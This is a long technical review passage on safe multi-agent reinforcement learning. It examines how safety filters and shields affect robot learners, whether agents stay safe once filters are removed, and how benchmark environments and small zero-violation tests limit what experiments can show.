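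## What coaching costs, and whether safety lasts after the coach is removed

A coach that overrides a robot changes both what the robot does and what it learns. Critics of shields and filters argue that constant correction slows a team down, and that agents may come to rely on correction instead of learning to act safely. Defenders reply that agents that crash less have more time to learn their task. Most experiments on this question involved a single learner.

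### What corrections do to the task

Choudhary (2025) argues in a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots*, that safety filters make agents stray from their intended paths because the filters react only when a collision is close. To address this, Choudhary trains an agent to avoid situations that trigger its neighbours' filters. The agent earns reward for progress towards its goal, loses reward for breaking its own barrier condition, and loses a point at each step when a neighbour's filter is about to intervene.

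Only one agent learned, and it trained in simulation without a filter. Its neighbours followed a fixed controller with a barrier filter. Over 20 random trials with two agents, the considerate agent cut the total time to finish by 24.1% compared with an agent that had no information about its neighbours' filters. With four agents, the reduction was 28.4%. The agents' paths also stayed closer to the ones they would have taken alone.

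These results show that consideration saves time. They don't show how much time the filters add, because no trial removed the neighbours' filters, and even a perfect driver sometimes has to make way for others. The thesis gives no collision counts for these trials, so the faster journeys may not have been as safe.

Filters can also make a machine jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering, as the policy keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps stopping it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that this can happen when a designer adds a filter to a policy that has never trained with one. When they flew a small drone along a set path with a filter on, a policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately than one trained without it, which followed the path poorly.

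Their training method filters every action and deducts reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. It also starts each episode from a state where the filter can find a safe plan. In their experiments, this eliminated violations during training and let the learner improve from less experience. Dawood and colleagues' robot formations also learned faster with a filter, but the four-agent teams in *MAMPS* reached their goals less often with a shield. A filter can speed up learning by preventing crashes, but it can also hinder agents when many of them need to pass each other.

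### Why a learner may keep proposing unsafe actions

With a shield at the junction, both robots keep learning to cross. Suppose the shield always stops robot B when both propose to cross. If A crosses, B waits and the reward is 10 whatever B proposes, so B has no reason to change its proposal. The robots will collide if the designer removes the shield.

A correction penalty of 1 breaks this tie, but B also has to allow for the times when A waits and only crossing earns anything. If A crosses with probability p, B's average reward is

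propose to cross: 10 − p

wait: 10p

Waiting is better only if p is more than 10/11, or about 91%. With a penalty of 10, waiting is better once p passes 50%. The shield always lets A through, so A learns to cross every time. B eventually learns to wait, and learns it sooner if the penalty is larger.

Once B has learned to wait from the correction penalty, it will stay safe without the shield as long as its policy doesn't change. But if B continues to learn from the task reward alone, it will start crossing again, because that reward is still higher for colliding than for waiting.

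The same problem arises with continuous actions, where a filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call it action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If a filter limits a robot to 1 metre per second near a wall, proposals of 1.1, 2 and 5 metres per second all become 1 and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 5 was a worse proposal than 1.1. Deducting the square of the correction would subtract 0.01, 1 and 16 points, giving the learner a reason to propose lower speeds. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proportional deductions often worked better than fixed ones or none.

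Markgraf and colleagues also compare two ways to connect a filter to a learner. Most designers treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learner has to discover its effects from experience. A designer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy network and train through it. But if the filter turns proposals of 5 and 4.9 into the same robot speed, the training signal in that direction is exactly zero. In their experiments with single learners, this aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the network. Adding a penalty for corrections undid much of the harm, and the built-in filter then matched or beat the usual arrangement in a range of tasks.

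*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes the problem in general terms by adding a function P(a | π, s) to the standard model of reinforcement learning. The function gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Expected reward then depends on the actions carried out. If a safe policy and an unsafe one lead to the same actions after correction, they earn the same reward, and training on that reward favors neither.

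### Recording the proposed action or the executed one

After each step, the training software records an action and its reward. When the shield stops B from crossing, the software could record the proposed action ("cross, 10"), which makes crossing look harmless, or the executed action ("wait, 10"), which correctly credits waiting but leaves no evidence that crossing was dangerous. B may also have earned 10 by crossing alone on other occasions, and its network could wrongly generalise from those.

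Whether the software should record the agent's proposed action or the action that replaced it depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn from actions chosen by the current policy, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that the software must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they can use either.

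### The run-time assurance ablation

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough test of these choices. Run-time assurance is software that monitors a controller and overrides unsafe commands. An ablation study changes or removes one part of a system at a time to find out what each part does.

The researchers trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. Each agent learned alone, using either PPO or SAC. One task was to keep a pendulum upright, and the other two were to dock a spacecraft, one in two dimensions and one in three. The spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that fell as it approached its target.

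The "simplex" filters switched to a backup controller at the last moment, while the barrier filters made the smallest correction that would keep the agent safe. To judge danger, either type could use a set of safe states that engineers had defined in advance, or simulate the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the agent safe.

After training, Hamilton and colleagues tested every agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The table gives results for PPO in the two-dimensional docking task with simplex filters. A violation is a step on which the agent broke the speed limit.

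| Training method | Filter type | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | Predefined | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | Predefined | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | Predefined | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter and penalty | Predefined | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | Predefined | 0% | 0% | 18 |
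| No filter or penalty | Simulated | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | Simulated | 91% | 93% | 1.0 |
| Filter, no penalty | Simulated | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Filter and penalty | Simulated | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | Simulated | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Hamilton and colleagues call agents dependent if their success and reward drop significantly when the filter is off. Agents trained with the simulated filter and no penalty fit this description, since their success rate fell from 92% to 34%. Agents can also keep succeeding at the task without the filter while behaving unsafely. Those trained with the predefined filter and no penalty docked about as often without the filter as with it, but they broke the speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average unfiltered episode.

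Recording the executed action worked badly for PPO. In the pendulum task, PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the filter on but only about 65 without it. SAC agents trained the same way lasted 200 steps in both tests, which supports the distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. The docking results provide little evidence about SAC, because its agents rarely docked under any training method. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to a reward designed with PPO in mind.

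The penalties reduced violations from 155 per episode to about one with the predefined filter, but made no difference with the simulated filter. Agents lost only 0.001 points per intervention, so with the 108 interventions in an average filtered test they would lose about 0.1, a tenth of the reward for docking. They lost much more, at least 0.1 points, for each step above the speed limit, but they never incur that deduction when a filter enforces the limit perfectly.

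The predefined filter seems to have let some speeding through. With it on, agents trained without penalties averaged −22.5 points, a far larger loss than the deductions for interventions could explain. Agents trained with the filter may therefore have learned to slow down because they sometimes broke the limit and lost points for it. Hamilton and colleagues didn't vary the size of the penalty, so their study can't confirm this.

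A filter can also make a good policy perform worse. In the three-dimensional task, PPO agents trained with penalties but no filter docked in 80% of unfiltered tests. In tests with a barrier filter that used simulation, the filter intervened at every step and success fell to 3%.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks dependence, and that whether a particular agent becomes dependent partly depends on chance. Penalties without a filter worked most consistently, but they allow violations during training. When those are unacceptable, the researchers recommend a filter with a correction penalty. The gap between 1 and 150 violations is too large to dismiss as chance. Smaller differences in success are less reliable, since agents trained without a filter or penalty docked in anywhere from 20% to 47% of unfiltered tests across four sets of runs that apparently used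 the same training method.

### Removing the filter from a team

In a more recent study, Gadipudi and colleagues tested whether a team of agents comes to depend on a safety filter. They trained three agents to cross paths among four obstacles, with a central barrier filter on throughout training, and then removed the filter. The agents trained with SAC collided in almost every episode, though they all reached their goals. Like the docking agents, they had learned to complete the task but not to do it safely without help.

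The researchers replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value only of actions in its records. They recorded the executed actions and trained the policy to favour those that had turned out better than expected. This reduced collisions to 8.0% of episodes. But the filter had kept the agents away from dangerous situations, so their records still contained few examples of how to escape from one.

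To fill this gap, Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial situations in which agents were about to hit each other, an obstacle or a wall. For each situation, they calculated how the filter would correct a simple goal-seeking controller, then trained the policy to imitate the corrected action. This is a form of distillation, in which one system learns to reproduce another's output. The extra training caused no collisions because the agents never had to enter these situations.

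| Training with the filter | Episodes with a collision, 3 agents | Agents reaching goals, 3 agents | Episodes with a collision, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Distillation only | 0.0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

All these results come from tests without the filter. The teams of 16 used policies trained with three agents, in a layout with two obstacles. Distillation prevented every collision in the three-agent tests, but a few agents did not reach their goals. Some of these failures come from the setting, because even with the filter only about 95% of agents reached their goals.

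Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors in imitation don't build up. Let h be an agent's safety margin and ν the amount by which its policy exceeds the approach speed that the barrier allows. For agents that control their velocity directly,

hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − αΔt)hₜ − Δt·ν

where Δt is the length of a step and α is the barrier's constant. Each step shrinks the effect of earlier errors by a factor of 1 − αΔt. If an agent starts safely and ν never exceeds some value ν̄, adding up all the errors gives a lower limit on the margin of −ν̄/α. With α at 1 per second and an extra buffer of 0.1 metres, an agent can therefore exceed the allowed approach speed by anything less than 0.1 metres per second, at every step, without colliding.

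A separate bound on the chance of a collision depends on how well the artificial situations cover those the team meets later. For agents that control their acceleration, as in the table, the theory's error term could use up most of the buffer, so the evidence for their safety comes mainly from tests. The researchers flew three or five small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

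### When a remedy for one learner fails in a team

Gadipudi and colleagues compared distillation with *CBF-RL*, which gives learners a correction penalty and another for breaking the barrier condition. They trained agents with each method, using the same filter, then removed the filter. The next table covers agents that control their acceleration and can sense only nearby objects.

| Agents and obstacles | Collisions, distillation method | Collisions, *CBF-RL* | Goals reached, *CBF-RL* |
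|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, 4 obstacles | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 3 agents, 2 obstacles | 0.0% | 22.7% | 99.3% |
| 3 agents, 4 obstacles | 0.0% | 44.0% | 11.4% |

*CBF-RL* worked well for a single learner, but with three learners and four obstacles, 44% of episodes had a collision and the agents rarely reached their goals. Turning the filter back on barely improved how often they reached them. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to the barrier penalty, which discourages agents from approaching anything, even though every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something. Gadipudi and colleagues designed the competing method and also adapted *CBF-RL* for teams, so another version might do better. Still, the result is a clear reason not to assume that a remedy for one learner will work for several.

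Correction penalties are also harder to interpret in a team. At the junction, if B proposes to cross, it loses a point only when A crosses too. As A's behaviour changes, the same proposal can go from safe to penalised. The filter may also correct an agent that isn't at fault. Choudhary's method avoids this problem by penalising the agent whose approach triggers a neighbour's filter.

Removing a team's filters also changes every agent's surroundings at once. An agent may have learned to pass close to a neighbour whose filter always made that neighbour brake. Without filters, the neighbour may not brake, a situation the first agent has never experienced. Larger teams also make mistakes more often. If each agent proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 steps, independently of the others, a team of ten will propose at least one on about 1% of steps.

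### Gradual withdrawal

A designer can reduce the coach's influence during training instead of removing it all at once. Huang and colleagues' adaptive teacher does this for a single driving agent, and Turchetta and colleagues prove that a student who rarely needs the teacher to intervene will rarely have accidents without the teacher. Neither result shows which kind of teaching best keeps students safe after the teacher is removed.

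*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) compared four teaching methods in CybORG, a simulated computer network under attack. A PPO agent learned to defend the network with guidance from another agent that had trained for 100 episodes. The researchers ran each method ten times, for 500 episodes per run, and tested both abrupt and gradual withdrawal of the teacher for three of the methods.

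The simplest method, reward shaping, gave the learner 2.5 extra points for choosing the teacher's recommended action, or 1 point for an action on the recommended computer. It made no noticeable difference. Adding the recommendation to the learner's observations didn't help either, because the learner never reliably connected it to an action.

Action masking had a stronger effect. At first, the mask allowed only the recommended action, and the learner immediately earned about 50 points per episode. As the mask weakened, its reward fell to about 40 before recovering. Removing the mask abruptly caused a larger drop. With a milder mask, which allowed any action on the recommended computer, the learner earned less at the start but its reward dropped less later. This fits the idea that the learner comes to depend on the coach, since a learner that can take only one action gets no experience of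 the alternatives.

The most successful method added an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the quantity that training tries to reduce. Apart from a term that encouraged exploration, the policy's loss was

σ × (usual PPO loss) + (1 − σ) × (−log π(aᵀ | s))

where π(aᵀ | s) is the probability that the learner chooses the teacher's action aᵀ in state s. If that probability is 0.1, the teaching term is about 2.3, and it falls to zero as the probability approaches 1. Training began with σ at 0, so the learner only imitated the teacher, then moved towards the usual loss. The learner matched the teacher's performance by about episode 20, compared with about episode 110 for an agent without a teacher. It did so whether the researchers withdrew the teacher gradually or abruptly.

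The untaught agent caught up by about episode 180, so teaching improved early training but not the final policy. Tholl and colleagues measured task reward, not harm, and their teacher was not a safety coach. But the auxiliary loss works much like Gadipudi and colleagues' distillation, because both train the policy itself to choose the teacher's action. Masking only changes which actions the learner can take while the teacher is present. This may be why the effects of imitation last better after the teacher is removed, although the two studies are too different to confirm this.

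Gradual withdrawal is also hard to time safely. If the coach steps back before the learner is ready, the learner will cause accidents. If the coach waits for proof that the learner is safe without help, the designer needs a way to test this without endangering anyone. Counting the coach's interventions helps, but only for dangers the coach can detect.

### Keeping the coach permanently

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that a learner's dependence on the filter isn't a problem if the filter stays on after training. The learner then trains for the conditions it will face, so a policy that would be dangerous without the filter may work well with it. Oh's proof about permissive filters also assumes that the filter stays on.

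A permanent filter can protect against very poor policies. Xu and colleagues tested their vehicle filter on ten unsafe policies from an early stage of training, and it prevented every collision, even on a map new to the policies. Filters that checked only one step ahead failed this test, even when they used exact vehicle shapes. Safety training matters less if the filter is reliable, but a weak filter may offer little protection.

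Agents can also learn to work with a filter that is never removed. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (2024) keeps a collision filter on each agent both during and after training. The agents share information about when their filters intervene, which the study found improved coordination. The goal is for agents to avoid situations where a filter would interfere with the task. WaltzRL, which trains language models, also keeps its feedback agent after training.

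A system that relies on a filter for safety needs that filter to work for as long as the agents operate. Gadipudi and colleagues' central filter needs every agent's position and proposed action, and takes longer to compute as the team grows. Each of their filter-free policies takes only 0.6 milliseconds, regardless of team size. A lost link or faulty sensor could also remove the filter's protection while the agents depend on it.

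A designer can prepare for such a failure by using correction penalties or distillation during training, testing the team without the filter in simulation, and still keeping the filter on after the test. At the junction, robots that had kept proposing to cross would collide in most meetings if the filter failed, but there would be no collisions if B had learned to wait for A.

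## How the methods are tested and what the tests can show

A team's safety score depends on what the test environment records as harm. Some simulators record harm when a robot goes near a wall, while others record it only when the robot crashes, so scores from different simulators aren't comparable.

### The main test environments

| Environment | Agents | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Groups of joints, usually in one simulated robot | Each step spent within 1.8 m of a wall or within 9 m of a moving bomb, or toppling over |
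| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | Groups of joints in one or two robot arms | Each step with the gripper within 2 cm of the table, or with a peg in a forbidden area |
| Safe MPE (multi-agent particle environment) | Discs that move on a flat surface | Collisions |
| Multi-vehicle MetaDrive | Cars | Crashing or leaving the road |
| Grid worlds | Markers that move between cells | Varies, but often sharing a cell or trying to swap places |

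Gu and colleagues built the first two suites to test MACPO. In one task, four agents each control two joints of an ant-shaped robot as it runs between walls. In another, the agents must lift an object 10 cm with a robot arm without letting the gripper touch the table. These tasks test teamwork, since one agent's push can send the whole body towards a wall, but they reveal little about how separate robots avoid each other. The ant's cost depends only on the position of its torso, so all its agents incur the same cost at the same moment. The task therefore can't show whether a coach corrects the right agent. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, a later version of the work, adds a third suite based on the simulator Isaac Gym.

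Safe MPE is more like the junction. Du and colleagues made it by adding costs to an existing simulator, and its agents navigate to separate goals, form a polygon or spread out along a line. The MetaDrive tests come from *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025). Ten cars share either a parking lot or an intersection, and a car that crashes or leaves the road is removed from the episode.

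Grid worlds have no common safety rule. The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues lists the best-known set, AI Safety Gridworlds, as a single-agent benchmark for side effects and badly specified rewards. Researchers who study shields for teams of agents usually forbid collisions.

Several of these environments are ageing. MACPO's setup instructions, as listed by the software index Ecosyste.ms, require mujoco-py, which its developers stopped updating after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite, avoids that package. Its *Safe Multi-Agent* page describes speed limits for eight ways of dividing robots into agents, as well as tasks based on automated warehouses and robotic hands. Its upkeep has also slowed. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* shows no release since 2023, and in late 2025 Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as February 2025.

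Researchers still use tests of this kind. The Peking University group PKU-Alignment featured Safety-Gymnasium among its main projects in July 2026, and *Co2PO* used speed-limit tasks the same year. The studies that used Safe MPE and multi-vehicle MetaDrive date from 2025, so they can't show whether anyone maintains those environments now. Grid worlds are simple enough for researchers to rebuild as needed.

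### Five measures

Task return is the total task reward in an episode. Violations during training measure the harm a team does while it learns, and violations by the final policy measure the harm that remains under normal operating conditions. Kushwaha and colleagues list achieving zero violations throughout training without a human supervisor as an open problem.

The intervention rate measures how often the coach overrides a learner. Researchers need to specify whether they count steps or individual actions, because a coach that corrects one of ten agents at every step intervenes on 100% of steps but changes only 10% of actions. A falling rate can mean either that the learners have improved or that the coach has become more lenient.

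The fifth measure is violations with the coach switched off, which shows how much of the safe behaviour the agents have learned. Some of Hamilton and colleagues' docking agents, for example, broke the speed limit on most steps without their filter.

Suppose three teams learn to use the junction. The first loses 20 points for each collision. The second has a shield that always stops robot B when both robots propose to cross. It also has a correction penalty, from which B eventually learns to wait. The third has the same shield but no penalty. Every robot starts by proposing to cross half the time and changes little in the first 100 episodes. By the end of training, robot A always crosses and B always waits in the first two teams, while both robots in the third propose to cross 90% of the time.

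| Measure | Collision penalty | Shield and correction penalty | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task return after training | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Collisions in first 100 training episodes | About 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions per 100 episodes after training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions per 100 episodes after training | No shield | 0 | 81 |
| Collisions per 100 episodes with any shield off | 0 | 0 | 81 |

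All three teams tie on final violations and have almost equal returns. A paper that reported only those two numbers would leave out the first team's 25 early collisions and the third team's dependence on its shield.

### What a count of zero proves

If a trained team has a probability p of at least one violation in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 50%, a team would complete ten episodes without a violation only about once in 1,000 tries, so such a record is strong evidence against a rate that high. If p were 10%, the team would do so 35% of the time, so the same record is weak evidence against a 10% rate.

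To find the highest rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence, set the chance of that record to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of 100 episodes has no violations, the 95% upper limit on the true violation rate is 3.0%, because 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.970. For 10 episodes, the limit is 25.9%, because 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no violations. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

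| Episodes, all without a violation | Highest rate at 95% confidence | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Du and colleagues' miniature vehicles |
| 10 | 26% | Hazra and colleagues' MetaDrive evaluations |
| 16 | 17% | Def-MARL's drone flights through a corridor |
| 32 | 9% | Gu and colleagues' evaluations |
| 100 | 3.0% | Du and colleagues' simulated tests |
| 500 | 0.6% | *MAMPS*, for each setting |
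| 1,000 | 0.3% | Dawood and colleagues' simulated formations |

The last column shows only the size of each test, and some of these teams did have violations. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A researcher who wants to show with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes therefore needs about 3,000 episodes without a violation. A proof about a shield can give a stronger guarantee than any practical number of tests, but only if the shield's model is correct.

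The formula also assumes that each episode is an independent test. Running a deterministic policy ten times from the same starting position in the same simulator repeats one test ten times. The steps within a long episode aren't independent tests either, because each step depends on the ones before it. The limit applies only to situations like those tested, so clean episodes in light traffic are weak evidence of safety in heavy traffic.

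Testing one trained policy also doesn't show how reliably the training method produces safe policies. Each training run depends on random numbers that set the network's starting values and the learner's early actions, so researchers repeat training with different random seeds. Gu and colleagues used five. If all five runs produced a safe policy, then by the same formula, up to 45% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. With three runs, as in the contract study, the limit is 63%. Extra test episodes can't lower these limits, because they only test the same policies more thoroughly.

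### Ten episodes in MetaDrive

Hazra and colleagues tested a constrained method, IP3O, that has no separate coach. Many penalty methods act only once a team exceeds its budget. IP3O also gives the team a small incentive to stay below it. If x is the estimated cost minus the budget, training tries to reduce a term equal to

x, if x is zero or more

α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is below zero

where α sets the size of the incentive. With α at 0.5, the term is −0.43 when the cost is 1 below the budget and −0.50 when it is 3 below. The team gains very little from the extra caution, so it has less reason to neglect its task.

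The cars trained for 2,000 episodes. At each evaluation, the researchers ran the current policy for 10 episodes, each of which ended when a car crashed or the scenario was complete. Even if none of the 10 had ended in a crash, the true crash rate could have been as high as 26%.

The paper reports the cars' collective reward in these tests but not how often they crashed. IP3O earned about as much reward as two rival methods. A crash cuts an episode short, so the reward partly reflects safety, but a faster team that crashes more can earn the same average as a careful one. Suppose a careful team earns 90 points in every episode, while a faster team earns 100 when it finishes and 50 when a crash stops it halfway. If the faster team crashes in two episodes out of ten, it also averages 90.

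Small evaluations are even more likely to mislead when a researcher runs many of them and keeps the best policy. Suppose five versions of a policy each crash in 10% of episodes, and each is tested on ten episodes. There is an 88% chance that at least one version will finish its test without a crash. The researcher would need to test the chosen version again on new episodes to get a fair estimate of its crash rate.

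### Comparing methods fairly

The largest differences in results between methods often occur when the agents also have different information. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shielded teams had far fewer collisions in training than their unshielded ones, but the shields also had a model that predicted collisions. Kushwaha and colleagues note that shields often rely on extra knowledge, such as a model, a list of safe states or an outside supervisor. The comparison shows that having a shield with a model is better than having neither, which is useful to an engineer who already has a model, but it doesn't show how well the unshielded agents would have done with the same model.

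In Du and colleagues' tests, the methods differ in several ways at once. Their method, SS-MARL, lets nearby agents exchange information and limits each agent to one expected collision per episode. InforMARL also lets nearby agents exchange information but uses a fixed collision penalty. RMACPO is MACPO with memory added, and RMAPPO is a standard algorithm with memory added. The table gives average collision costs over 100 tests.

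| Method | Information | Safety method | Policies | Cost, 3 agents | Cost, 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | Local, with messages | Budget | Shared | 2.06 | 7.00 |
| SS-MARL | Local, with messages | Budget | Separate | 3.90 | 8.50 |
| InforMARL | Local, with messages | Penalty | Shared | 3.93 | 14.03 |
| RMACPO | Global | Budget | Shared | 7.72 | 38.20 |
| RMAPPO | Global | Penalty | Not stated | 10.42 | 38.06 |

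SS-MARL with a shared policy had the lowest cost, even though its agents observed less than RMACPO's. Both methods had the same budget and task reward, so the difference between them probably comes from how their networks process information, not from the safety rule. InforMARL is a better comparison for the budget itself because it uses a penalty instead. With three agents, SS-MARL had an advantage over InforMARL only when its agents shared a policy, so sharing a policy mattered about as much as the choice between a budget and a penalty. With nine agents, SS-MARL had a clear advantage with either shared or separate policies.

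Episode length can also change the results. In nine-agent tests with 100-step episodes, every agent reached its goal only 3% of the time, even with the best version of SS-MARL. With 200-step episodes, a policy trained with three agents succeeded more than 90% of the time with teams of up to 96. The shorter limit may therefore have caused many of the earlier failures.

Unequal tuning can also decide a comparison. MAPPO-Lagrangian, for example, is sensitive to its step size. Hazra and colleagues set α to 0.5, 0.1 or 1.0 depending on the single-agent test suite. At 0.1, their learners earned more reward but often exceeded the cost limit. A fair test would allow every method the same number of tuning attempts, then compare the methods on situations not used for tuning.

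A method's training total should include the coach's own training. Peng and colleagues' guardian relied on an expert that had already trained at length, and the automatic instructor learned its plan from 30 students. If a coach will train hundreds of later teams, its designer can divide the coach's training steps and violations among them. For a single team, they should all be added to the learners' own.

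Averages can also hide rare but severe events. Suppose one ant robot comes too close to a wall for one step in each of 100 episodes, while another does so for 100 steps in one episode and never in the other 99. Both have an average cost of 1 per episode. Averaging only the worst 5% of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk, gives 1 for the first robot and 20 for the second. Even this measure does not reflect the severity of a collision if the simulator assigns a cost of 1 to both a light touch and a full-speed crash. A better record would include the speed of each impact or the damage it caused.

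Per-agent averages can make a large team look safer than it is. Du and colleagues report fewer than 5 collisions per agent in their team of 96, which could still mean hundreds of collisions in one episode.

### Separating the coach from its information

To find out what a coach contributes, a researcher could train four sets of teams, covering every combination of training with or without the coach and with or without its information as an extra input to the learners. For a shield, that input could be whether it classifies each possible joint action as safe. All four sets would need the same task reward, collision penalty, network size, training time and tuning budget, with at least ten seeds each.

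Suppose both robots at the junction use the same policy and lose 3 points for each collision. Each robot also receives a signal showing whether it has the right of way. The shield uses the same right-of-way order to determine which robot to stop.

| Team | Collisions in first 100 episodes | Collisions per 100 episodes after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no signal | About 25 | 83 |
| No shield, with signal | About 25 | 0 |
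| Shield, no signal | 0 | 0 |
| Shield, with signal | 0 | 0 |

The second team's results show that, after training, the signal could have prevented the 83 collisions per 100 episodes that separate the first and third teams, even without a shield. If only the first and third teams were compared, the shield would appear to have prevented them. At the start, the robots haven't yet learned what the signal means, so only the shield prevents the 25 early collisions.

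Information alone may not be enough for a learner that has to discover how to use it. For example, Tholl and colleagues' network defender gained nothing from seeing its teacher's recommendations as an extra input.

A fifth set of teams could have a coach that replaces actions at random moments, as often as the real coach does. Interruptions slow robots down, and slower robots may have fewer accidents. If random interruptions prevented as many accidents as the real coach's, its timing would add nothing. The researcher should run this control only in simulation.

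### Tests on real machines

Several teams have moved from simulation to hardware. Dawood and colleagues used three wheeled robots, Choi and colleagues flew three drones, and Gadipudi and colleagues flew three or five. Def-MARL, which has no coach, flew up to seven drones.

Du and colleagues also ran one test with three miniature vehicles and another with six, again without a coach. Cameras tracked the vehicles, the learned policy steered a simplified simulated version of each one, and motor controllers made the real vehicles follow the simulated paths. Neither test had a collision, but two successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Gadipudi and colleagues had one unsuccessful flight in 18, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24%.

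All these teams learned in simulation first, so the hardware tests show only that some finished policies can cope with real motors and sensors.

None of these studies describes a safety coach for a learning team in regular use outside research, though companies may have unpublished systems. In their April 2026 survey, Kushwaha and colleagues described the work still needed to turn safe reinforcement learning from "a laboratory curiosity" into a dependable part of autonomous systems.
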